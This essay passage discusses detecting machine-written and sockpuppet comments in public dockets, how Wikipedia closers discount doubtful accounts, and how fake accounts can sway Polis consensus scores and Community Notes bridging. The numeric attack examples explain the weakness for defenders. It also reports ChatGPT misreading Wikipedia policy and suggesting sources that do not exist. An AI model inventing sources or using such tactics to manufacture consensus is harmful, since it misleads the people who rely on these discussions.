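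Liang's finding therefore no longer holds for every detector, but the risk to second-language writers remains. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Many public comments are shorter than that. The same paper reports anecdotal evidence that detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI. Unlike a plagiarism checker, the paper notes, a detector can't provide evidence for its result, so a person wrongly flagged has nothing specific to rebut.

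Pangram's documentation excludes AI translations from the product's intended use, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). So a "human" or "AI" verdict on the Vietnamese-speaking shopkeeper's letter would mean little.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an assistant runs a detector on a docket of 10,000 comments, and the detector catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. If 1% of the comments are machine-written, the detector flags 90 of those 100, along with 198 of the 9,900 human comments. Only 90 of the 288 flagged comments, or about 31%, are machine-written.

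| Machine-written share | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 120 | 97% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its flags are less reliable when machine text is rare, because human comments then greatly outnumber machine-written ones. Lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would make about 90% of the flags correct, even in the first row.

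Someone who knows both error rates can estimate the share of machine text from the number of flags. In the first row, 2.88% of comments were flagged, and (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) gives 1%. But a small mistake about how often the detector flags human comments makes the estimate badly wrong. If that rate were 2.9% on this docket, 10,000 human comments would produce about 290 flags with no machine text present. Error rates vary this much between kinds of writing. In Janga and Zhan's tests, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages flagged 13.2% of 50-token extracts from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news stories.

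Even a correct flag shows only that a machine wrote the text. In the 40% case, all 3,600 correctly flagged comments could come from real people who asked a chatbot for help and agreed with what it wrote. Removing them from a count of opinions would then be a far larger error than the 120 wrong flags.

### Two FCC proceedings

For *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, ran the AI detector Pangram on all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, one about moving telephone networks to internet technology and one about space regulation. Pangram labelled 131 comments (91%) as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. It found smaller traces of AI in the other 11.

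Few of these comments seem to be machine-written, but we can infer little from this about the dockets that worry people. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign. According to the post, a flood is more likely in a larger docket. Both "fully AI" labels may also be mistakes, since a false-positive rate of just over 1% would be enough to produce two in a sample this small.

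Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the post from prompts by the institute's president, Scott Wallsten. That doesn't affect Pangram's scores, but it is a reason to be careful with the post's interpretation of them. For example, in a filing by the satellite operator Embratel TVSAT, the early sections scored below 4% and several later ones above 50%. The post suggests that lawyers wrote the core and used AI for the more routine parts. This is plausible, but Embratel is a Brazilian company, so translation might also explain some of the pattern.

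### Timing, account age and shared votes

Timing can connect comments even when their wording differs. If 400 differently worded comments arrive within ten minutes, something probably prompted them. It might have been a script, but it could also have been an email to a group's members or a mention on television. A steady rhythm through the night, such as one submission every three seconds, points more strongly to software. An assistant that has only dates can't see such a rhythm, and posting dates can also mislead. If an agency posts a week's backlog in one morning, the comments can appear to have arrived all at once.

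A new account may be a sockpuppet, or it may belong to a recruited supporter or someone who has just found the site, so account age is weak evidence on its own.

Shared votes can be more informative, but only when compared with how often honest people agree. Suppose two accounts vote the same way on 20 statements. If each pair of votes had an even, independent chance of matching, this would happen about once in a million times. In a polarised debate, though, two honest people on the same side might have a 90% chance of agreeing on each statement, which would give them about a 12% chance of matching on all 20. 1,000 such people form almost half a million pairs, so about 60,000 pairs would match perfectly even if nobody cheated. An investigator would therefore learn more from two accounts that share unusual votes than from two that vote as their side usually does.

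### Internet addresses in New Mexico

Server records, unlike the public text of comments, can show that many comments came from one place. Project Jupiter, a large data centre planned in New Mexico to serve Oracle and OpenAI, needs an air-quality permit. After residents and elected officials said their names had appeared on supporting comments without their permission, Attorney General Raúl Torrez's office analysed all 17,419 comments. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports suspicious patterns on both sides.

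Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same form letter supporting the permit. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent only one comment. Most of these comments listed out-of-state telephone numbers. About 4,700 other comments, mostly opposing the permit, came from just 17 addresses, an average of more than 270 each. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of those officials told Torrez's office that they hadn't written or authorised them.

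The 22 comments are the strongest case, because the officials' denials support the technical record. The other patterns are harder to interpret. Seventeen addresses could belong to a few people inventing names. As with the shared address in Los Angeles, they could also belong to a platform that forwards its users' comments, or to a volunteer with a tablet at a county fair. Rejecting every address with many comments would have removed thousands of opponents and kept nearly all the supportive form letters, even though the false names residents had reported were on supportive comments.

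Separate addresses don't prove consent either. Three residents told the news site Source NM that the project's canvassers had asked for their email addresses after they expressed doubts about the project or opposition to it. They soon received messages thanking them for commenting. Oracle replied that the project's website had passed on every comment it received, including hundreds of opposing ones, and that canvassers are trained to ensure that only willing residents comment. If true, this shows that the website didn't filter out opponents, but not that everyone named on a comment had agreed to it.

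Torrez concluded that many of the comments did not come from "members of the public acting on their own". That wording conflates organised commenting with the use of false identities, since a real supporter who signs a form letter isn't quite acting alone either. Elsewhere he said, more carefully, that the findings don't establish who was responsible for any particular comment. He asked the state's environment department to preserve the records, set the flagged comments aside and mark them as unverified.

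An assistant working from a public docket would not have these addresses, and nor would one reading a Wikipedia debate.

### Asking the people named

The most direct way to check whether people sent the comments under their names is to ask them. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed federal rule on 401(k) retirement accounts. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), the comments apparently followed five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died. Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the people named, and in five cases the person or a relative said that person hadn't submitted the comment.

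Those answers are good evidence that some of the comments were false, but they don't give a rate, because the number of people who replied isn't known. More than 30,000 comments opposed the rule, and Raw Story mentions no similar check of those, so the five cases also don't show which side had more false names. A lack of replies also limited what the Los Angeles air agency could learn, since only 5 of the 172 people it contacted responded.

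An automatic thank-you email is an easy way to check with every commenter, and it was how the three New Mexico residents learned of the comments submitted in their names. A message with a link to confirm or reject the comment would be better, but it won't expose a fake commenter if whoever made up the name also controls the email address. An assistant could suggest such a check, but it shouldn't email thousands of strangers without the agency's approval.

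### Who pays for each mistake

Wrongly excluding a comment silences a real person. Second-language writers are more likely to be wrongly excluded, and a low overall error rate can hide this. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 second-language writers and 1% of 8,900 other people. Its overall error rate is 1.9%, but 100 of the 189 people wrongly flagged are second-language writers, who make up about a tenth of all the writers. People who sign form letters face a similar risk from software that removes duplicates, and most people in either group who are wrongly excluded will never learn that an assistant left them out.

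Including an invented comment harms the real people on the other side by reducing their share of the count. It also harms anyone whose name was stolen, because they now appear to hold someone else's opinion. Enough invented comments can mislead the agency and everyone subject to its rule.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that detector users first decide how many false accusations are acceptable, then set the threshold to match. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could limit wrong flags to 0.5% of human text and still catch nearly all machine text. At that rate, 50 of every 10,000 human comments would still be wrongly flagged. This may be tolerable if a flag prompts a second look, but not if it deletes the comment. Marking a comment as unverified, as Torrez asked, is better than deleting it because the agency can remove the mark later.

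### Checking identity in advance

A site can also check people before they comment. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs like the one on the current Regulations.gov form, but these don't catch false names or show who wrote the text.

Asking commenters for a little more information has modest benefits and drawbacks. In Planning Magazine, Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback, suggests asking people for their ZIP code or their stake in the issue, or letting them comment anonymously once the organiser has validated them. Kelly Hickler, a public engagement consultant, warns in the same magazine that people may stay away if they fear their data will leak. A ZIP code reveals little about a person, but it doesn't prove that the sender lives there. A passport scan is stronger evidence, but requiring one excludes people without passports and may frighten off an employee who wants to criticise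 an employer.

Even a small change to how people submit can affect access. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over requests for environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email after receiving long, error-filled submissions written with AI. People must now use a web form or post. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), one official thought the form would make the real argument easier to find. Others worried about accessibility and people who weren't "tech savvy", and one pointed out that anybody could paste AI text into the form. The form may well have made appeals easier to read, but it doesn't establish who wrote them.

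A proof-of-personhood credential aims to show that someone is a distinct person without revealing which person. An issuer checks each applicant once, perhaps with an identity document, a meeting or an iris scan, and gives them a digital credential. In a well-designed scheme, the credential produces a different code for each docket. If somebody comments twice on one docket, the site can tell because the codes match, but nobody can use the codes to track that person across dockets.

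This would be a strong defence against one person posing as a thousand. If each comment also needed approval on the holder's phone, a canvasser couldn't file one for a resident who had only asked for information. But the issuer has to be trustworthy. People without suitable documents or phones, or who refuse a biometric scan, would need another way to take part. People could also sell or lend their credentials. And a credential wouldn't show whether someone lived in the affected town, belonged to a campaign or used a chatbot.

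The site would also have to share the results of its checks. If it checks every commenter but publishes only the text of their comments, the checks don't help an assistant reading the docket identify who they are.

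## How Wikipedia closers treat suspected sockpuppets

Most Wikipedia closers can't check the identities of the people whose disputes they settle. The Wikipedia essay *Advice on closing discussions* describes how closers deal with this. On Wikipedia, an "essay" is advice from editors that the community has not formally adopted, although the June 2024 text of this one agreed with official policy on the main points.

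### How a close works

Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* describes a dispute among editors over whether a 2026 Indian action film was propaganda for Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalist movement. The editors repeatedly undid one another's edits, then opened a request for comment (RfC), a discussion that invites editors from across the site to help settle a question.

The closer of such a discussion should have no stake in it and, according to the essay, ideally shouldn't care about the outcome. A strong wish to close one particular RfC is a warning sign. An editor with firm views on Indian politics, for example, should join a debate on that subject rather than close it.

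The closer reads the whole thread, along with the policies and earlier discussions that participants cite. Under the policy that applied to the film, an article must represent views in proportion to their prominence in published sources. The closer therefore gives no weight to a comment like "I've seen it and it's propaganda." A list of a dozen reviews that call the film propaganda is a strong argument if the reviews exist, which the closer may have to check. Arguments based on official policy generally outweigh those based on an essay. The closer disregards arguments that misread the policy or answer a different question.

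The number of editors on each side is secondary. An invalid argument stays invalid however many editors repeat it. But policies need interpretation, and if two readings are equally defensible, the closer can consider which one more participants found convincing.

The closer then writes a statement that gives the result and the reasons for it. A good statement also sets out the losing side's arguments, so that side can see they were considered. It discusses arguments and avoids naming editors. Other people usually carry out the result, because a closer who also rewrites the article can look partisan.

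Anyone who thinks the closer got it wrong is supposed to raise it with the closer first, and can then appeal on a public noticeboard. Reviewers there ask whether the close was a reasonable reading of the debate, not whether it was the best one. For extremely contentious questions, a panel of administrators, typically three, may write the close.

Closers who decide the question themselves have cast a supervote. Suppose nobody in the film debate mentions that the studio took government money, but the closer knows that it did. Using this fact to settle the debate would be a supervote even if the fact were important, because the participants had no chance to respond to it. The closer should post the fact as an ordinary comment and let someone else close.

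Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, raises a more basic objection in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*. He argues that grading arguments in this way selects winning and losing editors, and complains that the closing essay never mentions compromise. The essay's 2024 text does mention it once, in a warning against imposing a compromise that no participant suggested. That hardly answers his complaint, but a closer who invented a compromise would also be casting a supervote. The essay does encourage closers to look for points on which the two sides already agree.

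### Whether closers count votes

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the quality of an argument matters more than whether a majority or a minority holds it. Editors call the "keep" or "delete" at the start of a comment a "!vote", because "!" means "not" in many programming languages. The essay *Of course it's voting* disagrees, arguing that closers do count votes and give some more weight than others.

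There is good evidence for the dissenting view that numbers matter. The closing essay offers a rough guide that "no consensus" results usually have between 30% and 70% support, which would be strange if closers ignored numbers. Some closers have also openly used numerical scores. *Arbitration Committee/Requests for comment/Article creation at scale/Closing statement* (RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor, 2022) reports the result of a discussion about creating articles in bulk. One question asked editors to rank seven items without making clear how the rankings would be scored, so the three closers improvised a points system.

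"Weighted voting" therefore seems a fair description of many closes. Shareholders' votes are also weighted, but everyone at a shareholders' meeting knows the weights in advance. A Wikipedia closer chooses the weights after reading the votes and can set some to zero. This helps against sockpuppeteers because they can't be sure how much an extra account will count, but it leaves honest participants unsure about their own votes too. A biased closer could also adjust the weights until the preferred side won. The written reasons and the appeal are meant to catch such bias.

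### Less weight for doubtful accounts

The closing essay suggests roughly the following weights.

| Comment | Usual weight |
|---|---|
| From an account blocked for sockpuppetry | None |
| From an account with no other interests, or a recruited supporter | Little or none |
| From someone who isn't logged in | Closers disagree |
| From a long-standing editor with a one-day block over something unrelated | Probably full |
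| "Per the editor above" and nothing else | Considered after fuller comments |
| "Strong oppose" instead of "oppose" | No extra weight |

Participants can help the closer by tagging comments from accounts that have made few or no edits elsewhere. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy listed this among the site's defences in April 2024. Anyone can check whether a tag is accurate, and the tagged comment stays in place. The closer may then give new accounts much less weight, especially if many of them express the same opinion. This can be unfair to a newcomer who had something to say, but the closer can still use a good argument from a new account.

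Closers don't need to identify sockpuppets to give little weight to comments that say only "per the editor above". A dozen such comments add little to a debate about arguments, whether they come from one person or twelve. According to the closing essay, this approach can backfire, because honest editors may have nothing to add to an overwhelming argument and may not bother to write a paragraph against an absurd proposal. Language models have also weakened the defence, since a sockpuppeteer can now give every account its own paragraph with almost no effort.

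Sometimes nobody can tell how many people are behind a group of accounts. Suppose eight accounts in the film debate use the same phrases and edit the same few articles at the same hours. They could belong to one person or to eight members of a fan club. In 2005, the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that rules on conduct disputes, decided that such accounts "may be treated as one user with sockpuppets". The policy applies similar reasoning to closely connected people, such as a couple sharing a computer, if they edit with the same objectives.

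The one-user rule means nobody has to work out whether the accounts belong to one person, which is often impossible to tell. If the eight accounts really are eight fans, seven people lose their say, but their shared argument remains in the debate. Wikipedia also forbids recruiting people to support one side, so a fan club that organised its members to comment would have broken a rule anyway.

Neither defence of Wikipedia's rule works for a federal docket. Treating the 2,500 form letters supporting the OMB grants rule as one user could leave 2,499 real people out of an estimate of support, even though they would have broken no rule.

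### A separate page for accusations

An editor who suspects sockpuppetry files a report on a page called Sockpuppet investigations. The evidence is usually a pattern of edits that two accounts share. If the evidence is strong enough, a volunteer with access to a tool called CheckUser can look up the accounts' IP addresses in the server log.

Wikipedia's policy requires a CheckUser to have good cause specific to an account before checking it, and bans "fishing", which means checking accounts in the hope of finding something. So a closer couldn't ask for a check on all forty people who opposed a proposal just because forty seemed like a lot. CheckUsers also try to avoid revealing personal information when they report their results.

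As in New Mexico, neither shared nor separate addresses prove whether one person is responsible. Some second accounts are also legitimate. For example, someone may use one for privacy when writing about a subject that is controversial in their family. However, undisclosed second accounts generally aren't allowed in debates about how Wikipedia is run.

Keeping accusations out of the debate helps keep it calm and focused. The policy warns that calling people "meatpuppets" tends to inflame a dispute, and an argument about who is real can easily distract from the one about the film. Investigators also need stronger evidence than closers do. A confirmed sockpuppeteer may face an indefinite block and public exposure of the linked accounts, so the evidence has to hold up when others examine it. A closer needs only a reasonable doubt to give a day-old account less weight, and the account's owner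 can go on editing.

The separation isn't complete, since participants can mention their suspicions in the RfC itself, and the closer then decides how much weight the accounts deserve. An investigation may also finish after the debate does. If sockpuppetry is proved later, the closer may have reason to revise or reverse the result, according to the closing essay.

### Two ways to end without a result

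"No consensus" means that the community is split, as when forty experienced editors divide evenly over the film and both sides have good sources. A closer uses "consensus cannot be evaluated" when the discussion is too unreliable to show whether the community is split or overwhelmingly agrees, for example because sixty new accounts arrived overnight and the closer can't separate recruits from ordinary readers. The essay also distinguishes a third case, in which too few people took part to show anything.

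All three may have the same immediate effect. For example, an article normally stays if its deletion debate ends without consensus. But the wording affects what people can say later. An editor can fairly tell others that the community considered the question and divided if the closer found "no consensus". That would be false if the closer found that nobody could evaluate consensus, and there would be a stronger case for asking again soon.

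According to the essay, the second finding is very rarely the only result of a discussion. Usually the closer can discount the suspect accounts and read what remains, or answer part of the question. Closers may also mistake their own confusion for a fault in the discussion. The essay advises closers who don't fully understand a thread to leave it for someone else, which seems particularly relevant to an assistant summarising a long technical argument.

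### Flooding a debate to void it

Another reason to keep such findings rare is that someone might want one. Suppose 16 editors want to delete an article about a small company and 4 want to keep it. One of the 4 is the company's publicist, who expects to lose.

With just three extra "keep" accounts, the publicist could reduce support for deletion from 80% (16 of 20) to just under 70% (16 of 23). A closer who followed the rough percentage guide would then find no consensus, and the article would stay. Forcing a change takes many more accounts. In the debate with seven editors for keeping an article and five for deleting it, three false accounts gave deletion a bare majority, but it would need twelve to pass 70%. The wide range of results treated as no consensus makes it hard for sockpuppets to force a change but easy for them to block one.

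The publicist could also win by cheating in a way everyone notices, as long as the fake accounts are hard to tell from the real ones. If 200 obviously fake accounts turn up, the closer ignores them and the count is still 16 to 4. So the publicist needs to mix in some older accounts and some genuine customers of the company. If the closer then gives up and voids the debate, the article stays up.

Someone who wanted an article deleted would gain nothing from flooding the debate to get it voided, because the article would stay. Whoever benefits from the default outcome has a motive to void the discussion, and that default varies across Wikipedia. In disputes about living people, a lack of consensus often leads to contentious material being removed, so a flood would more likely come from someone who wanted that material removed.

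A subtler tactic is to pose as the other side with strawman accounts, which Wikipedia's policy bans by name. The publicist might post foolish arguments for deletion, or create a dozen "delete" accounts that obviously belong to one person, so that the 16 real editors come under suspicion. An account's owner may not hold the opinion the account expresses, so a closer who penalizes the side with the most suspicious accounts may reward the person who made them.

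One way to handle suspected sockpuppets is to judge only the arguments. If the case for deleting an article is that no independent source has written about the company, 200 accounts opposing deletion don't refute it, but a single newspaper profile might. Foolish arguments for deletion don't weaken the good one. This approach works well when policy supplies a clear test and badly when the question is partly one of taste. It also gives closers more power, and so more opportunity to cast a "supervote" by imposing their own view instead of the discussion's consensus.

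Closers can also rerun the discussion with restricted participation. Wikipedia already has a suitable status, "extended confirmed", which an account gets after 30 days and 500 edits. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors reviewed these requirements this summer in a discussion with 163 comments from 74 people. They made only one change, which is that the 30 days will now count from an account's first edit instead of its registration. Until now, a sockpuppeteer could meet the 30-day requirement by registering accounts and leaving them idle.

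A cut-off date would be even stronger. If only accounts active before the first debate may join the second, nobody can create a qualifying account in response to the dispute. But this shuts out honest newcomers, who may include the people who know most about the company, and it doesn't stop someone who already owns several old accounts. The article also stays up during the rerun, so a publicist who only wanted to keep it up for another month succeeds.

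Closers can also settle part of a disrupted discussion. Czarking0 and colleagues describe an ordinary RfC with 89 participants on whether to restructure a feature about articles needing improvement and add it to the main page. The closer found consensus for the overall proposal but not for some details of how to carry it out. In a flooded debate, the closer could similarly settle any point on which the established editors on both sides agree.

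A closer should void the whole debate only as a last resort, because voiding it gives the default outcome to whoever wanted it. If the arguments settle the question, the closer can base the decision on them and explain why the flood made no difference. If they don't, rerunning the debate with restricted participation is better than leaving the flood's result in place.

### Language models in comments and articles

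In January 2025, editors agreed in an RfC to discount "obvious use of generative LLMs" in discussions, according to Bri, Smallbones and Soni (2025) in *Latest news from Centralized discussions*. Under the current talk-page rule, which Bjork-James (2026) quotes in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, editors may strike out or collapse a comment that a language model obviously generated rather than merely refined. They may also close a formal discussion early if its opening statement is machine-written, and the discussion can reopen once the person who started it explains the idea in their own words.

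Wikipedia's information page on language models explains that comments are useless in a discussion if they don't represent anyone's actual thoughts. People who repeatedly post such comments risk a block. The page makes an exception for people who use a model to express their own ideas better, such as a non-native speaker checking grammar. It recommends a translation tool over a chatbot for translating a whole comment. The Vietnamese-speaking shopkeeper could write her comment in Vietnamese and use a translation tool. If she gave a chatbot a few notes and posted the result, other editors might hide it.

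This is stricter than the rules for federal dockets, where an agency has to answer a significant point even if a machine wrote it. Wikipedia has a better reason to be strict because its participants are supposed to answer one another, and someone who pasted in an argument they don't understand can't defend it or change their mind about it. If a generated comment identifies a real error in an article, the error is still worth fixing, even if someone hides the comment.

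The word "obviously" protects people who merely write like a chatbot, which is sensible because detectors have often mistaken second-language writing for machine text. It also means the rule mainly catches careless users. A sockpuppeteer who edits the chatbot's output or asks it for a plainer style will usually escape.

Editors have been stricter about articles. A guideline from March 2026 prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions for translation and for suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. The earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. By August, editors had also extended the criteria for deleting pages without a debate to "unambiguously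 LLM-generated pages".

The same guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone punishes an editor. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models notes that some people write like a language model. Accusations of misusing language models had already become a problem. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, found that a significant share of conduct disputes on one major noticeboard involved misuse of a language model or an accusation of it.

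### Discussions that nobody closes

The talk-page rule that Bjork-James quotes covers comments, nominations and opening statements but doesn't mention closing statements. A generated close might still fall under the information page's broader advice against generated comments, and participants could appeal it like any other close. But the rule's wording doesn't rule out a closer reading the debate and using a model to sort the arguments or check for any they missed.

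*Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (Im, Zhang, Schilling and Karger, 2018) draws on 7,316 requests for comment (RfCs) from seven years of the English Wikipedia and interviews with ten frequent closers. Many discussions that would have benefited from a formal close lingered without one, and the participants' interest and expertise affected the chance of a resolution. A statistical model predicted which RfCs would go stale with about 75% accuracy, and was nearly as accurate a week after a discussion opened.

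According to the closing essay, a discussion doesn't need a closing statement if the editors have already agreed and moved on. But if they still disagree, leaving the discussion unclosed has the same effect as voiding it, because whoever prefers the existing text wins by default.

Closes may depend on very few people. *Who Decides What Stays and Why?* (2026), a study of deletion debates on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, found that a small and shrinking pool of closers has the authority to decide them. A few experienced closers may be consistent and good at spotting familiar sockpuppets, but their blind spots also affect a large share of the results.

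Editors have reasons to distrust an AI assistant with closing discussions, even though it could clear a backlog quickly. In 2025 Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales tried ChatGPT on a draft article and suggested that it could help with reviews. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* reports that ChatGPT's response misidentified Wikipedia's policies, suggested sources that don't exist and recommended press releases, which the policies prohibit. A closer who misunderstood the policies would misjudge arguments that depend on them.

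That is weak evidence about what current models can do, and even then the results depended on the task. Bjork-James describes how the editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 Thinking look for errors in each day's featured article for a month. It suggested 56 errors, and Bayer confirmed 38. A tool that is right about two-thirds of the time is very useful to someone who checks each suggestion, but it would be a poor closer because a close takes effect unless somebody objects.

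### Which norms an assistant can borrow

The rule against supervotes also applies to an assistant, and may be harder for it to follow than for a person. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about most subjects, so it can easily add a consideration that no commenter raised. If a user asks what a docket shows, that consideration doesn't belong in the answer, however good it is. The user can ask separately what the assistant thinks of the proposed rule.

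An assistant can also keep arguments separate from suspicions about the people who made them, as Wikipedia does. It can describe a cluster of new accounts without calling anyone a sockpuppet. It also needs no special authority to distinguish a discussion where participants are divided from one where their views can't be determined.

Wikipedia's closers weigh arguments against written policies that participants know are the standard. This is harder to do in other public discussions. In a debate about a town's new bus lanes, one commenter may care most about disabled passengers and another about delivery times, and no policy ranks the two. An assistant that declared one side's arguments stronger would mostly be reporting its own priorities. For a federal docket, the governing statute may list factors for the agency to consider, but it rarely settles how much each one should count.

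Discounting suspect accounts also depends on safeguards that an assistant usually lacks. A Wikipedia closer has a public record and must answer questions about a close, and participants can read the result and overturn it. According to the closing essay, a close has only as much authority as editors will give it. If the closer wrongly ignores eight real people, all eight can see what happened and complain.

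When a user pastes the same debate into a private chat, those eight people won't see the assistant's answer, so they can't point out that they are real or ask why their comments disappeared. The user can't easily notice the mistake either, unless the assistant says it left their comments out. Many users may also rely on the same model, so a habit such as giving less weight to awkward English could affect thousands of discussions, whereas a human closer's prejudice affects only the debates that person closes.

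A community could give an assistant some of this accountability by posting the assistant's draft close publicly, letting participants object for a week, and having a named editor take responsibility for the final version. Participants could then challenge what the assistant discounted, as they could with a human closer. The editor would still have to read the debate to be able to answer their objections.

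## Measuring agreement on deliberation platforms

A Wikipedia closer can decide to give a day-old account little weight, but on a deliberation platform, software counts the votes, and often nobody looks at individual accounts. Some platforms limit the effect of a flood by looking for statements that people on opposing sides both support, so extra votes from one side make little difference. However, the software has to work out the sides from the votes, which can include votes from false accounts.

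### How Polis forms groups

Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Each cell holds an agree, a disagree, a pass or nothing, since most people vote on only some statements. The software reduces this table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, then divides the map into clusters. *Opinion Groups*, published by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says the clusters help participants see where people who think differently from them stand.

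These groups depend partly on the software's design. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The software looks for between two and five groups, so it will normally divide even people who agree about almost everything. It also updates the groups as votes arrive, starting from the previous grouping each time, so the result depends on the order of the votes. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch in 112 conversations, the number of groups changed in 42 of them, usually increasing. Neither number is necessarily right, but a headline such as "the town has two camps" may partly reflect the order in which people voted.

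The files Polis publishes don't contain enough information to reproduce the official groups. If an assistant removes suspect accounts and regroups everyone else, it can't tell whether a difference from the official groups came from the removal or from its own grouping method. It would need to group the votes by the same method with and without the suspect accounts, then compare the results.

### Group-informed consensus

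Polis scores each statement by its support within every group. For one group, the software calculates

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from having too much influence. If only one person in a group has voted and that person agrees, the formula gives 2/3 instead of 100%. The Computational Democracy Project calls the product "group informed consensus".

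Suppose 136 people in a town vote on two statements, and the software puts 98 of them in group A and 38 in group B.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Support overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run late buses on Fridays | 79 of 98 agree (0.80) | 27 of 38 agree (0.70) | 78% | 0.56 |
| Close Mill Street to cars | 97 of 98 agree (0.98) | 3 of 38 agree (0.10) | 74% | 0.10 |

A simple count makes the two proposals look about equally popular. The consensus score is higher for the buses, because group B likes them and hates the street closure.

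Now suppose somebody adds false accounts.

| What the false accounts do | Support overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 join group A and support closing Mill Street | 85% | 0.10 |
| 40 pose as members of group B and support closing Mill Street | 80% | 0.54 |
| 40 pose as members of group B and oppose the late buses | 60% | 0.28 |
| 18 form a third group and oppose the late buses | 69% | 0.03 |

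The hundred accounts in group A have almost no effect, as the formula is meant to ensure. Forty accounts in group B have far more: they can make the street closure look nearly as widely accepted as the buses really are, or halve the score for the buses. The third group is the attack that needs the fewest accounts. Its 18 accounts nearly wipe out the consensus score for late buses, even though a simple count would still show 69% of voters in favor.

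This example keeps the real participants in their original groups. In practice, new accounts would change the map and might move real participants between groups. The 18 accounts might also end up in an existing group instead of forming their own.

The Computational Democracy Project explains that one small group united against a statement can stop it from scoring well, even if everyone else supports it. This power is deliberate and protects real minorities from being outvoted, but the formula gives an invented minority the same power. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

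Posing as a member of group B takes little effort if the organiser doesn't require a login. Gelauff explains that Polis normally recognises participants by a cookie, a small file in their browser, so someone who clears it may count as a new person. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. At that pace, one person could imitate 40 typical participants in less than three hours, and the median conversation had only 332 participants. Gelauff dropped two of 271 conversations over doubts about the integrity of their votes. We can't infer from this how common manipulation is, because a careful impostor's votes would look normal.

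Removing false votes afterwards may not undo their effect. Polis is designed to show statements more often if they have attracted agreement, although a bug disabled this between March 2025 and July 2026. If the first few voters pass on a statement, later participants may rarely see it. False accounts that vote early can therefore affect which statements real people vote on. This matters most in conversations that admit many new statements, where the median participant voted on only 15% of those available.

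### Bridging in Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a similar idea without dividing people into separate groups. Contributors write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses the same core method.

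The software predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all these numbers by finding the values that best fit past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that a viewpoint is a position on a single axis, and the two sides of zero form two camps. If one camp loves a note and the other hates it, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the ratings and the helpfulness score stays low. X normally requires a helpfulness score above 0.40.

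For a single note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the bottom. Suppose every rater at −1 gives a note 1 (helpful) and every rater at +1 gives it 0 (unhelpful). The line crosses the middle at 0.5, and subtracting a baseline of 0.17 leaves a score of 0.33, so X doesn't show the note. Adding a thousand raters at −1 who also give it 1 wouldn't move the line. But if false accounts make up half of the raters at +1 and rate the note helpful, the average there rises to 0.5. The line then crosses the middle at 0.75 and the score is 0.58, so X shows the note. The real calculation is more complicated, partly because it pulls every estimate towards zero, but it has the same weakness as Polis.

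Selvam and colleagues measured this weakness in a simulation using X's published ratings. Simulated accounts could acquire rating histories that placed them in both camps. With fewer than ten extra ratings, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could then have passed the threshold, as could up to 31.6% of all notes below it. None of the notes that scored badly enough for X to label them unhelpful could have passed with so few ratings, so the risk is greatest for borderline notes. They estimated that moving one note would cost about $30, mostly for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers.

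These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it requires some helpful ratings from each camp. The second check does little against someone with accounts in both camps. A note that wrongly appears may also attract honest ratings that get it removed.

Because of this research, X now calculates a separate score from ratings it requested from contributors, and holds a note back if that score differs too much from the overall one. Attackers can choose which notes to rate on their own, but they can't easily choose which notes X will ask them to rate. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. This figure is for an idealised version of the check and doesn't measure how well X's version works. Four of the paper's seven authors work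 on Community Notes, though they also had the most to lose by publishing the flaw.

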